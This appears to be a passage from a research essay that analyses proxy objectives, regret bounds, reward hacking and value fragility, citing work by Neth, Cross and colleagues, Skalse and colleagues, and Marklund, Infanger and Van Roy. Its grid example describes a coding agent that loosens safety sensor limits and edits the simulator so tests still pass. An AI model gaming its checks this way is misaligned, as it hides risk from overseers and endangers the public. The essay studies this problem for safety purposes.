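Neth has two objections to the compactness condition in Theorem 2. The first is that it is too weak to explain why maximizing a proxy does harm. The department example satisfies it, yet the department that started at x = y = 2 gained slightly because of the floor at zero. People can sometimes raise a floor deliberately. If journals rejected everything with a significance below 2, the department that started at x = y = 3 would end at (4, 2), with its true value still 6.

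The second objection is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true objective that is bounded below. With such an objective, every feasible state is worth at least u when u is low enough. The set of those states can't be compact, since attributes can fall forever without breaking the limit. Neth's example squeezes the department's true objective between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)). The best state is the same as before and is now worth 0.9987. Compactness fails here, but maximizing the proxy, publications, still leads to the corner, which is worth only 0.986.

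This matters because there are good reasons to prefer bounded objectives. Neth notes that unbounded ones cause problems in decisions under uncertainty. Cross and colleagues, whose own results are all for bounded objectives, show one such problem, which bounded scores prevent. If scores have no upper limit, an optimizer can keep raising its expected score forever by leaving most of the probability on worthless states and putting a tiny amount on better and better ones.

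I think the second objection is easy to answer in Neth's example. The part of the proof of Theorem 2 that establishes harm deals with one value of u at a time, so it needs compactness only for that u. In the squeezed department, the states worth at least u form a compact set for every u above 0, so the conclusion holds for all such u. For example, with a floor of −10 on significance, maximizing publications gives a true value of 0.003. The harm is still serious, though the true value gets arbitrarily close to the bottom of its range rather than arbitrarily low.

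The repair doesn't work for every bounded objective. It fails, for example, when each attribute's contribution has its own upper and lower limits, as in the true value 1/(1 + e^−x) + 1/(1 + e^−y). The best state is then worth 1.93. Maximizing publications gives 1.49 if the floor on significance is 0, and at least 0.98 however low the floor is. The department can lose at most about half of the best possible value, because ruining one attribute removes only what that attribute contributes. How bad a low floor can be therefore depends on whether disaster in one respect can cancel out everything else, which is a question about values.

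### Optimizers that stop short or care a little

All of this assumes that the optimizer runs to the limit. On the path described earlier, the department that starts at x = y = 3 reaches its highest true value, 6.58, after 47% of the eventual rise in publications. Its true value stays above the starting level until 80% of the rise, then falls below it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theorem called Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about the true objective, however small, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy carrying no more than that amount will lead to better performance than an agent could achieve with no information. The theorem needs a mild condition, that some of the policies that look equally good to an uninformed agent are in fact better than others. It shows that such a proxy exists but doesn't tell a designer which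 one to choose.

Stopping early does not always help either. Significance may fall to 1 along a path before the number of papers rises, so the true value may fall from the start.

An agent may also optimize to the limit while giving some weight to the true objective. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to such an agent. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluation covers. It puts weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the evaluation and the remaining 1 − λ on the true objective. Suppose there are two qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, total effort is 100, and the evaluation covers only one quality, at its correct value.

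| Weight on the evaluation (λ) | Effort on the covered quality | Effort on the omitted quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Wang and Huang prove that for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the agent falls short of the best true value and never gives an omitted quality more effort than would be best under the true objective. This is the mildest harm on the scale, though they call it inevitable. An agent that puts half its weight on the true objective loses 5% here. Their model also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, which excludes cases like the rested staff.

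They also argue that the problem grows as AI agents gain tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and evaluation can't keep up. The evaluation would then cover a shrinking share of the qualities, but the harm wouldn't necessarily grow. If we extend the square-root example to many qualities and keep λ at 0.5, the agent loses at most about 6% of the best true value, when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities. As the share falls further, the loss shrinks towards zero, because most of the agent's effort goes to qualities where only the true objective guides it. For an agent that optimizes only the evaluation, the loss does grow, towards 100%. The omitted-attribute theorem is about this second agent, and I don't know of a good estimate of how close real systems come to it.

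### Neth's balance conditions

Compactness was one attempt to say when it is bad for omitted attributes to end at their floors. Neth proposes two other conditions.

Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that maximizes the true objective has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximizing the proxy puts all the omitted attributes at their floors, so under this condition it can't reach a best state, and the regret is positive. The department meets the condition because its best state has a significance of 3.32, which is above the floor.

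Neth defends the condition by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of them, and a reasonable bargain would leave something for the others. This is plausible for attributes that matter a good deal, but the condition fails in the earlier example, where significance is worth less than 1/19 of a paper. If significance is worth a tenth of a paper, the condition holds but the regret is only 0.02. Minimal Balance therefore guarantees some regret but does not determine how much.

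Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worth less than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were. In the department, a state without significance is worth at most 4.25, so the condition holds for the department that started at 6 and fails for the one that started at 4, which matches what happened to them. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a best state is worth at least as much as the starting one and so can't have that attribute at its floor.

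Actual Balance assumes most of what it is meant to prove, but it turns a vague worry into a question people can discuss, such as whether any feasible increase in publications could make up for a complete loss of significance. They need to find only one attribute for which the answer is no.

Looking at one attribute at a time can also miss harm. With a third attribute z, such as teaching quality, suppose the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20 and the true objective is x + y + z. Starting at 2 on all three gives a true value of 6. A state without significance can still be worth 6.5 if papers and teaching rise enough, and so can a state without teaching if papers and significance rise enough. Actual Balance therefore fails, but maximizing papers removes both significance and teaching and leaves a true value of 4.17. To establish harm, it would be enough to require that every feasible state with all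 the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the start.

Each condition also depends on how much the numbers in the true objective mean. Someone may be confident that one state is better than another without believing it is 2.4 units better.

| Condition | What it establishes | Rescalings of the true objective that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | True value falls below any chosen level if a floor is low enough | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
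| Actual Balance | The outcome is worse than the start | Any that keep the order of the states |
| Minimal Balance | The outcome is short of the best | Any that keep the same best states, even if they scramble the rest |

Compactness and Minimal Balance are independent of each other. The squeezed department satisfies Minimal Balance without compactness. Neth shows the reverse by changing the limit to 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the true objective to x + 2y, with both floors at zero and x left out of the optimized objective. Compactness holds, but Minimal Balance fails because the best state has x at its floor of 0 and y ≈ 3.58. Maximizing y alone leads to the same state, so leaving out x does no harm.

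### Measuring the loss

Minimal Balance guarantees that the ideal proxy loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees that the actual proxy loss is positive. The two losses differ by the best true value minus the starting true value, which is the same for every proxy. For the department that began at x = y = 3, this difference is about 0.64, the improvement it could have made by optimizing the true objective.

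Ideal loss is useful for deciding whether to replace the proxy. If working out the true objective and pursuing it would use up the equivalent of 1 unit of research, the department should do so, because it would gain 2.4. If it would use up 3, the department is better off with the publication count. Actual loss is useful for deciding whether to optimize the proxy at all. For the department that started at x = y = 2, the actual loss is negative, so if finding the true objective would use up 3 units, counting publications would still be slightly better than doing nothing.

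These comparisons need more than an ordering of states. Squeezing the true objective between 0 and 1 keeps the states in the same order but reduces the ideal loss from 2.4 to 0.013, so the cost of measurement has to be on the same scale. Neth also assumes that only one state maximizes the proxy. If several do, they may differ in true value, so he suggests taking the worst of them or assigning probabilities to the paths the optimizer might follow.

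## Objectives that are nearly right

A designer might include every attribute that matters and still get the objective slightly wrong. The possible harm depends on how the error is measured. If the proxy is close to the true objective at every feasible state, a short proof shows that the regret is bounded. If it is close at nearly every state, an optimizer may still end up at one of the exceptions, and the outcome can be the worst the model allows.

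### Small errors everywhere

Let U be the true objective and P the proxy, and suppose they differ by at most e at every feasible state. Let s be the state with the highest true value and t the state with the highest proxy score.

1. U(t) ≥ P(t) − e, because the two functions differ by at most e at t.
2. P(t) ≥ P(s), because t has the highest proxy score.
3. P(s) ≥ U(s) − e, because the two functions differ by at most e at s.

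Together these give U(t) ≥ U(s) − 2e, so the regret is at most 2e. The proof assumes nothing about attributes, resources or floors, and it holds however strong the optimizer is. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If two states are worth 1 and 0 and e is 0.5, the proxy can score both at 0.5, and the optimizer may pick the worthless one, giving a regret of 1, which equals 2e.

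The regret is usually much smaller than the bound. Suppose the department from earlier sections, with its limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, uses the proxy x + 0.9y when the true objective is x + y. Significance, y, can't exceed 4.25, so the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.425 and the bound on regret is 0.85, but the actual regret is 0.004.

For a system that earns reward continually, the bound applies to each time step, as *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'* points out. Optimizing a reward function that is wrong by at most 0.01 can lose up to 0.02 reward per step, or 20 over a thousand steps. If the best policy earns 1 per step, that loss is only 2% of its total reward.

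The proof uses the proxy's error at only two states, the best state s and the state t that the optimizer picks. The regret is at most the amount by which the proxy undervalues s plus the amount by which it overvalues t, and errors at other states do no harm. But nobody knows which state is t until the optimizer has found it, and a state is more likely to be t if the proxy overvalues it.

A similar argument bounds the regret when the objective omits an attribute. Suppose the true objective is P + wa, where a is the omitted attribute and w is its weight. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest feasible levels of a. Moving from the true optimum s to t can't lower P, because t maximizes P, and the move lowers a by at most R. The regret is therefore at most wR.

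| Weight of significance (w) | Floor on significance | Bound (wR) | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −1000 | 1004.25 | 1002.3 |
| 0.01 | −1000 | 10.04 | 9.96 |

In the last row, significance is worth only a hundredth of a paper per unit, yet the loss from leaving it out is still greater than the value of the best state. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the floor can fall without limit, so R grows without limit and no fixed weight is small enough to make the omission safe. If the range is fixed and modest, leaving out an attribute with a small weight is a small mistake.

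### Small errors on average

To know that a proxy is close everywhere, developers would have to know its largest error over all feasible states. They can more realistically sample some states and count how often the proxy is wrong. Cross and colleagues study what such a test guarantees. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes the test, then let the agent optimize the world.

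In the simplest setting, the world has finitely many states, and the proxy and the true objective both take values between 0 and 1. A proxy passes if it differs from the true objective on at most a fraction β of the states. By Theorem 4.1, if the true objective isn't constant and gives no state a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. The test is therefore safe only if it requires the proxy to match the true objective on every state. To see why one error is enough, suppose the proxy scores the worst state at 1 and matches the true objective everywhere else. Every other state scores less than 1, so any optimizer ends up at the worst one.

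Their example is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. The trains crash if both turn.

| Switches | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This proxy is right about three states in four. The 2e bound is uninformative here because the error at the crash is 1, so the bound allows a regret of 2 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

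The definition of a catastrophic proxy covers every optimizer, and one that Cross and colleagues describe is easy to calculate. It multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kP), where e is the mathematical constant and k is the optimization pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the four states start equally likely, it gives the following results.

| Pressure (k) | Chance of a crash when optimizing the proxy | Expected true value when optimizing the proxy | Expected true value when optimizing the true objective |
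|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

With more switches, the single bad state is a smaller share of the total. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so a proxy that is wrong about one of them is right about more than 99.9999% of them. At first, the same optimizer then behaves quite differently. Suppose that, out of a million states, 100,000 are worth 0.9, one disaster is worth 0 but has a proxy score of 1, and the rest are worth 0.5. At k = 50, the expected true value is 0.90, and the proxy looks excellent. At k = 115 the expected true value is 0.45, and at k = 150 it is 0.03. If the disaster were ten times rarer, the collapse would come only about 23 units of k later, so rarity gives little protection if k keeps growing.

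Theorem 4.2 is more encouraging. If the true objective takes at least three values and gives some states a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of these perfect states and at least one more. For example, if 1,000 states in a million are perfect, a proxy that is wrong about 1,000 or fewer can't be catastrophic. This depends on the cap at 1, since a proxy that could score the crash at 1.1 would need only one error to be catastrophic.

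It also depends on a strict definition of catastrophe, under which every optimizer must reach the worst outcome. If going straight were worth 1 in the railway example, a proxy that also gave the crash a 1 would not count as catastrophic, because some optimizers would choose to go straight. The optimizer in the table would still crash the trains half the time. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy outside their definition can do harm with some optimizers.

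### Thin spikes

Their second model has infinitely many states, each described by n numbers between 0 and 1. The true objective and the proxy are continuous, and each must reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. A proxy passes if, on a state sampled from some probability density, the chance that it is wrong by more than α is less than β. Theorem 5.1 shows that for every true objective and every α and β between 0 and 1, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes.

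The proof builds such a proxy. Suppose that n is 1, the true objective is the number x, α is 0.05, β is 0.01 and the researchers sample uniformly.

1. Restrict the true objective to values between 0.025 and 0.975, which changes it by at most 0.025 at any state.
2. At x = 0, the worst state, add a spike that reaches 1 and comes back down to 0.025 at x = 0.003.
3. At some other state, such as x = 0.5, add a dip to 0 that extends 0.003 on each side, because the proxy must reach 0 somewhere.

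The proxy differs from the true objective by more than 0.05 on at most 0.9% of the line, so it passes the test. Its average error is about 0.004. But its only maximum is at x = 0, where the true value is 0. A proxy with a thinner spike at x = 0 would pass a stricter test and still have its maximum there.

If there were only one worst state and researchers knew what it was, they could rule out a total catastrophe by testing proxies against that state directly. Cross and colleagues note that proxies leading to states almost as bad would still pass the test.

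They also concede that their spiked proxy is "not particularly natural". One reply is to limit how quickly the error can change from one state to the next, say to at most 5 per unit of distance. If the proxy is wrong by 1 at some state, it must then be wrong by more than 0.05 at every state less than 0.19 away. In one dimension, those states make up at least 19% of the line, so the test would catch the error. In ten dimensions, a ball of that radius fills less than a five-millionth of the space, so the proxy passes easily. Smoothness can turn a good average into a guarantee, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is very large in the real world.

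The test fails because it measures the error on the researchers' sample, while the harm depends on the error in the states the optimizer reaches. If the optimizer could make no state more than 100 times as likely as it was in the sample, its average error would be at most 100 times the sample's. Quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the best-scoring part of a base distribution, are based on this idea.

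### Wrong rates of exchange

A proxy can also include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues cover these tradeoff proxies in Theorem 6.1. A state is efficient if no feasible state is at least as good on every attribute and better on one. When the feasible set is bounded, optimizing some tradeoff proxy brings the true value to η or lower if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less.

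Suppose the true objective is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, neither attribute can be negative, and a + b is at most 10. The best state has a = 10 and b = 0, for a true value of 20. Maximizing the proxy gives a = 0 and b = 10, for a true value of 10. No tradeoff proxy can do worse here, because every efficient state has a + b = 10 and therefore a true value of at least 10.

A much smaller change in the weights matters just as much. Maximizing the proxy a + 1.01b leads to the same bad corner, while maximizing a + 0.99b leads to the best state. These two proxies are nearly identical, but neither is uniformly close to the true objective, 2a + b. No matter how you rescale a + 1.01b, it differs from 2a + b by about 5 at some feasible state, so the 2e bound allows a regret of about 10.

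In the department example, the limit is curved, so the optimum moves gradually as the weights change. The next table uses an assumed floor of −1000 on significance and compares proxies that count a paper at several times its worth with a proxy that leaves significance out.

| Weight the proxy gives a paper, relative to its worth | Significance at the end | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
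| 10 times | 0.86 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | −2.34 | 1.97 | 4.7 |
| 1000 times | −5.65 | −1.32 | 8.0 |
| Significance omitted | −1000 | −995.68 | 1002.3 |

Giving significance a thousandth of its proper weight is far better than giving it none. A weighted sum would push significance to −1000 only if it counted a paper at about 2 × 10³⁰² times its worth. Theorem 6.1 still applies, since the worst corner is efficient and some tradeoff proxy leads there, but a weighted sum leads there only with weights this extreme.

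Other tradeoff proxies that lead to the floor look ordinary. One is x + 0.05 × 2ʸ, which rises with both attributes. Near the best state, it counts a unit of significance as about a third of a paper, which is a moderate error. But each unit of significance lost halves both the weight the proxy gives to significance and the hours freed by giving up another unit, so the exchange favours papers all the way down. Maximizing this proxy ends at the floor, with a true value of −995.68. A designer who checked the exchange rates only near the present state would have had little warning.

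A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state under the true objective only in more restricted cases. By Corollary 6.1, this can happen for some true objective and tradeoff proxy only if the feasible set contains a state that, compared with any other state, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one. If the budget in the earlier example had to be spent in full, so that a + b was exactly 10, every state would meet this condition, and optimizing a + 2b would lead to the worst one. If a and b could instead each be raised to 5 independently, every tradeoff proxy would lead to the best state. Cross and colleagues consider both shapes of feasible set unnatural. Most real cases probably fall between them, where a tradeoff proxy can lose a lot but not everything.

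### Proxies that never mislead

Regret depends only on where optimization ends. Training often stops partway, so it would be reassuring to know that improving the proxy can never make things worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

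Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a reward.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The omitted room never outweighs a difference in the others |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Two rooms are always worth more than one |
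| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

So omitting an attribute or ignoring fine distinctions can be safe for this robot, but only if its behavior is fixed. Once it can act at random, the proxy in the first row fails too. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, while another cleans only the attic. The first earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true objective. The second earns 1 under both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

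Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a proxy and a true reward are unhackable over all policies, then one of them is constant or they rank every policy in the same order. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums don't rise in the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small changes in any direction are still available.

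With a finite set of policies there is always a nontrivial unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. You can find one by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies tie, just before they would swap places. There may be few pairs that can tie this way. In one tiny environment with four fixed policies, Skalse and colleagues found 12 possible rankings without ties, and in each one only two of the six pairs of policies could be made to tie without making the whole reward constant.

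This is a much stricter standard than low regret. Suppose the true objective is 2a + b and the proxy is 2a + 1.01b, with a + b at most 10 as before. Lowering a by 1 and raising b by 1.99 raises the proxy by about 0.01 and lowers the true objective by 0.01, so the pair is hackable. But maximizing the proxy gives a = 10, which is also the true optimum, so the regret is zero. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They are particularly unconcerned about complex behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Such behaviour makes a pair hackable, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a solution to climate change and then abandon it.

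They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". This claim is stronger than the theorem, as the example with 2a + 1.01b shows. They advise treating reward learning as a way of producing a policy and validating the policy before deployment. This advice doesn't depend on that conclusion.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition as particularly strict. It proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to only two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. If the proxy's optimal policy earns strictly more proxy reward than the reference, it also earns at least as much true reward. This rules out an outcome worse than the reference, which is often what people most want to avoid. But the guarantee allows any amount of regret relative to the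 best policy, and it doesn't cover the intermediate policies during training.

### From existence to likelihood

Most of these results are existence claims, and Cross and colleagues concede that the results don't show how likely training is to produce a bad proxy. They expect that with a strong test "the most natural proxies will be well-aligned with humanity", and they would like someone to calculate the probability.

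Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which Pan and co-authors optimized hand-built proxies in nine settings, which led to reward hacking in five. Pan and co-authors chose those proxies to study reward hacking, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often a trained proxy fails.

One obvious approach is to assume that training favours simple functions, and Cross and colleagues cite evidence that it generally does. A simplicity prior makes a function less probable the longer its shortest program is. A spike at the worst state takes extra code to describe, and 20 extra bits would make the function about a million times less probable.

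However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language can be designed to make any particular function short. For example, suppose programs are strings of bits and some catastrophic proxy passes the test. We can define a new language in which a program that begins with ten 1s runs the rest of its bits in the old language, and every other program prints the catastrophic proxy. The new language can still express everything the old one could, but a random program prints the catastrophic proxy with a probability of at least 99.9%. The same construction works for a harmless proxy. Cross and colleagues therefore say that a simplicity prior can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as you like, and that a useful answer needs a stronger assumption about which language matches the training process.

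Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the common response that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. That response is less reassuring here, because samples from the researchers' test distribution may never land on a thin spike, and until one does, the true objective and the spiked proxy fit the data about equally well. More data of the same kind limits how wide any remaining spikes could be, but doesn't show that there are none.

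How much this matters depends on what you want from a test. In the discussion accompanying *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that safety work has to provide something close to verification. An engineer responsible for the world's largest bridge would want to simulate it rather than rely on the record of smaller bridges. By that standard, Theorem 5.1 is a serious result, because it shows that passing the test can't certify a proxy. Another participant was trying to predict what learned systems will be like, and for that purpose the theorem is weak evidence.

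The discussion also considers whether learned functions really have spikes. Katja Grace, the researcher whose essay started it, suggests that the usual examples of misspecified values are like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils, whereas a machine-learning system's imperfect idea of a face usually looks like a face. A commenter replied by proposing to look at the image that a classifier scores as most like a cat, and quoted a finding that optimizing an image to activate a network produces noise and meaningless fine patterns. These observations are compatible because a learned system's typical outputs can look right while its highest-scoring input, which is what the theorems are about, looks wrong. But image classifiers are a narrow case, and it is hard to say how much they reveal about a more capable system's picture of what people want.

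### The claim that value is fragile

Much of this work responds to *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He claimed that a future will be almost worthless unless it is shaped by "a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". His examples each leave out one component of human values. If the goal system lacked boredom, for instance, an otherwise excellent future might repeat a single experience forever.

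Nobody has proved this claim, and a simple version of it, that any error at all is ruinous, is false. By the 2e bound, optimizing a proxy that is within 0.01 of the true objective everywhere, on a scale from 0 to 1, loses at most 0.02. Yudkowsky could accept this, since a proxy that close has arguably inherited human values in detail. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 are closer to his claim, because they show that a system can agree with people about almost every state and still lead to the worst one. But they prove only that some such systems exist, whereas his claim covers every future without the right inheritance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does cover every subset proxy, but only when the floors are low enough.

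His examples also assume that disaster in one respect can cancel out everything else, as it does when an objective multiplies its attributes instead of adding them. Suppose the department's true objective is x × y instead of x + y. Its best state is then worth about 11, and maximizing publications brings the true value to 0 even though significance can't fall below 0. Yudkowsky thought human values contain several components whose loss would leave the future worthless, which makes them more like the product than the sum.

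*Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'* proposes treating fragility as a measure of sensitivity, which depends on the kind of error and on what happens after it. Giving a flawed objective to a powerful maximizer is different from giving it to a milder optimizer. In the railway proxy, for example, the same error leaves the expected true value at 0.44 when k is 3 and 0.01 when k is 50. Wentworth replies that it is cleaner to leave the optimizer out and ask under which measures of distance value is fragile, since a small distance in human concepts may be a large one in a machine's representation. His version is closer to the theorems, which give opposite answers for uniform and average distance.

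*On the fragility of values* draws a similar distinction by a different route. It argues that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out fully, but fragile while they are being defined. Suppose a system maximizes U + W, where U is the true objective and W is an irrelevant term that crept in. By the same reasoning as for omission, the regret is at most the range of W, so it is small when that range is small. The argument assumes the system already has U, whereas the difficulty Yudkowsky described is getting U into the system.

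## How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy prove a lower bound on how many bits of information about the true objective a proxy must carry before a highly capable agent can safely maximize that proxy. The bound can be a few bits or hundreds of gigabytes, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another.

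### Two ways of knowing nothing

The true reward in their model gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The score is the same regardless of how the agent brought the outcome about, which is what they mean by a consequentialist objective. The theorem doesn't cover a reward for imitating human actions, because that reward judges the actions themselves. The designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

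They compare this agent with two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which uses no information about the environment or the true reward, such as the actions of an untrained neural network. The best expected true reward from such a policy represents the world before anyone deploys the system. The second is an agent with an uninformed reward, which knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a function unrelated to what people want, such as the output of an untrained network.

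The second baseline can be far worse than the first. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce images that score highly, and people would probably dislike the result.

An expected true reward is called catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which lies somewhere between the two baselines. On the scale of harm set out earlier, this is worse than the start but not the worst possible, because an agent that maximized the negative of the true reward would do more damage.

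Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. Recorded outages fall while the risk of a major blackout grows. An agent that did nothing would have left the grid as it was, and one that acted at random would probably never have got a change accepted.

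### The bound

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. Expected attainability averages this over the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the greatest expected attainability of any outcome, let a be the safety threshold, and let b be the average true reward from optimizing the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. Theorem 1 states that a proxy whose maximization reaches the threshold must carry at least

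D(a, b) / p bits about the true reward, where D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. It measures how much information a designer has to convey to raise the result from b to a when every outcome is attainable. With a threshold of a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits.

| Greatest expected attainability (p) | Bits needed if b = 0.01 | Bits needed if b is one in a million |
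|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| One in a thousand | 2,300 (290 bytes) | 9,000 (1.1 kilobytes) |
| One in a million | 2.3 million (290 kilobytes) | 9.0 million (1.1 megabytes) |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion (290 gigabytes) | 9.0 trillion (1.1 terabytes) |

The information a safe objective needs grows less than fourfold when good outcomes become ten thousand times rarer, but a thousandfold when outcomes become a thousand times less attainable. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on attainability.

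Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so all the comparisons hold at most 38 kilobytes, an eighth of what an attainability of one in a million requires. But a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a lot of text about what people like, so its size, not the comparisons, limits how much information it holds. The largest model they trained has 4 billion parameters, which take up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At an attainability of one in a trillion, no training data could make a model of that size safe to maximize.

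The theorem covers every way of producing a proxy and concerns the average over the true rewards and environments the designer considers possible. This makes it closer to a statement about likelihood than the proof that some proxies can be close on average and still catastrophic. But the likelihood comes from an assumed distribution, and the theorem requires that each outcome's true reward is drawn independently from the same distribution and that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable.

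### Why contingency plans multiply the bits

A toy version of the model shows where the division by p comes from. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, one outcome in a hundred is safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Each outcome is attainable with probability one in a thousand, independently of the others. Nine policies in ten lead to safe outcomes, so acting blindly works well even though 99% of the attainable outcomes are unsafe.

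1. Sort all the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, and let the environment make one group attainable. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-thousand chance.
2. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score.
3. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy needs a good favourite in every group.
4. A favourite chosen blindly is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits about the group. Rewards are independent, so knowledge about one group doesn't help with any other, and the total is at least 2,300 bits.

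Concentrating on some of the groups doesn't reduce the information needed. To guarantee a safe favourite in half of the groups and ignore the rest, the designer would need 6.6 bits for each of 500 groups, or about 3,300 bits.

You can also think of the proxy as a list of safe outcomes to try in order, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare to a contingency plan. If the agent could reach every outcome, naming one safe outcome would be enough, which would take about 6.6 bits. If it can reach only one in a thousand, a list of 693 safe outcomes has an even chance of containing one it can reach. That list takes about 4,600 bits, twice the theoretical minimum.

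### What counts as one outcome

In the coding example, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound is on the number of bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which depends only on the fraction of outcomes that are safe. That number would be a terabyte only if about 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion outcomes were safe. The fraction could be that small if nearly every conceivable log is gibberish, but then a short description of what logs look like would rule out most of the unsafe outcomes. Such a description is impossible if rewards are independent.

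Attainability also depends on how finely outcomes are described. If the record includes 40 coin tosses that nobody controls, no outcome has an attainability above one in a trillion. Theorem 1 then requires 290 gigabytes, even though people don't care how the coins landed.

Theorem 2 deals with this by grouping outcomes into cells. The true reward is the same throughout a cell and independent between cells, and the bound uses the attainability of whole cells. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy doubt that this helps much. If the environment is deterministic, and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all out of reach, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. If outcomes in a cell are instead attainable independently, the figures are very different. The table assumes a threshold of 0.5, b = 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million for each outcome.

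| Outcomes per cell | Bits needed if a cell is attainable all or nothing | Bits needed if its outcomes are attainable independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 3.7 |

Real cases probably differ here. A designer who wants a disease cured may accept many different cures, and the agent needs only one of them to be feasible. But if the goal is physically impossible, all versions of it fail together.

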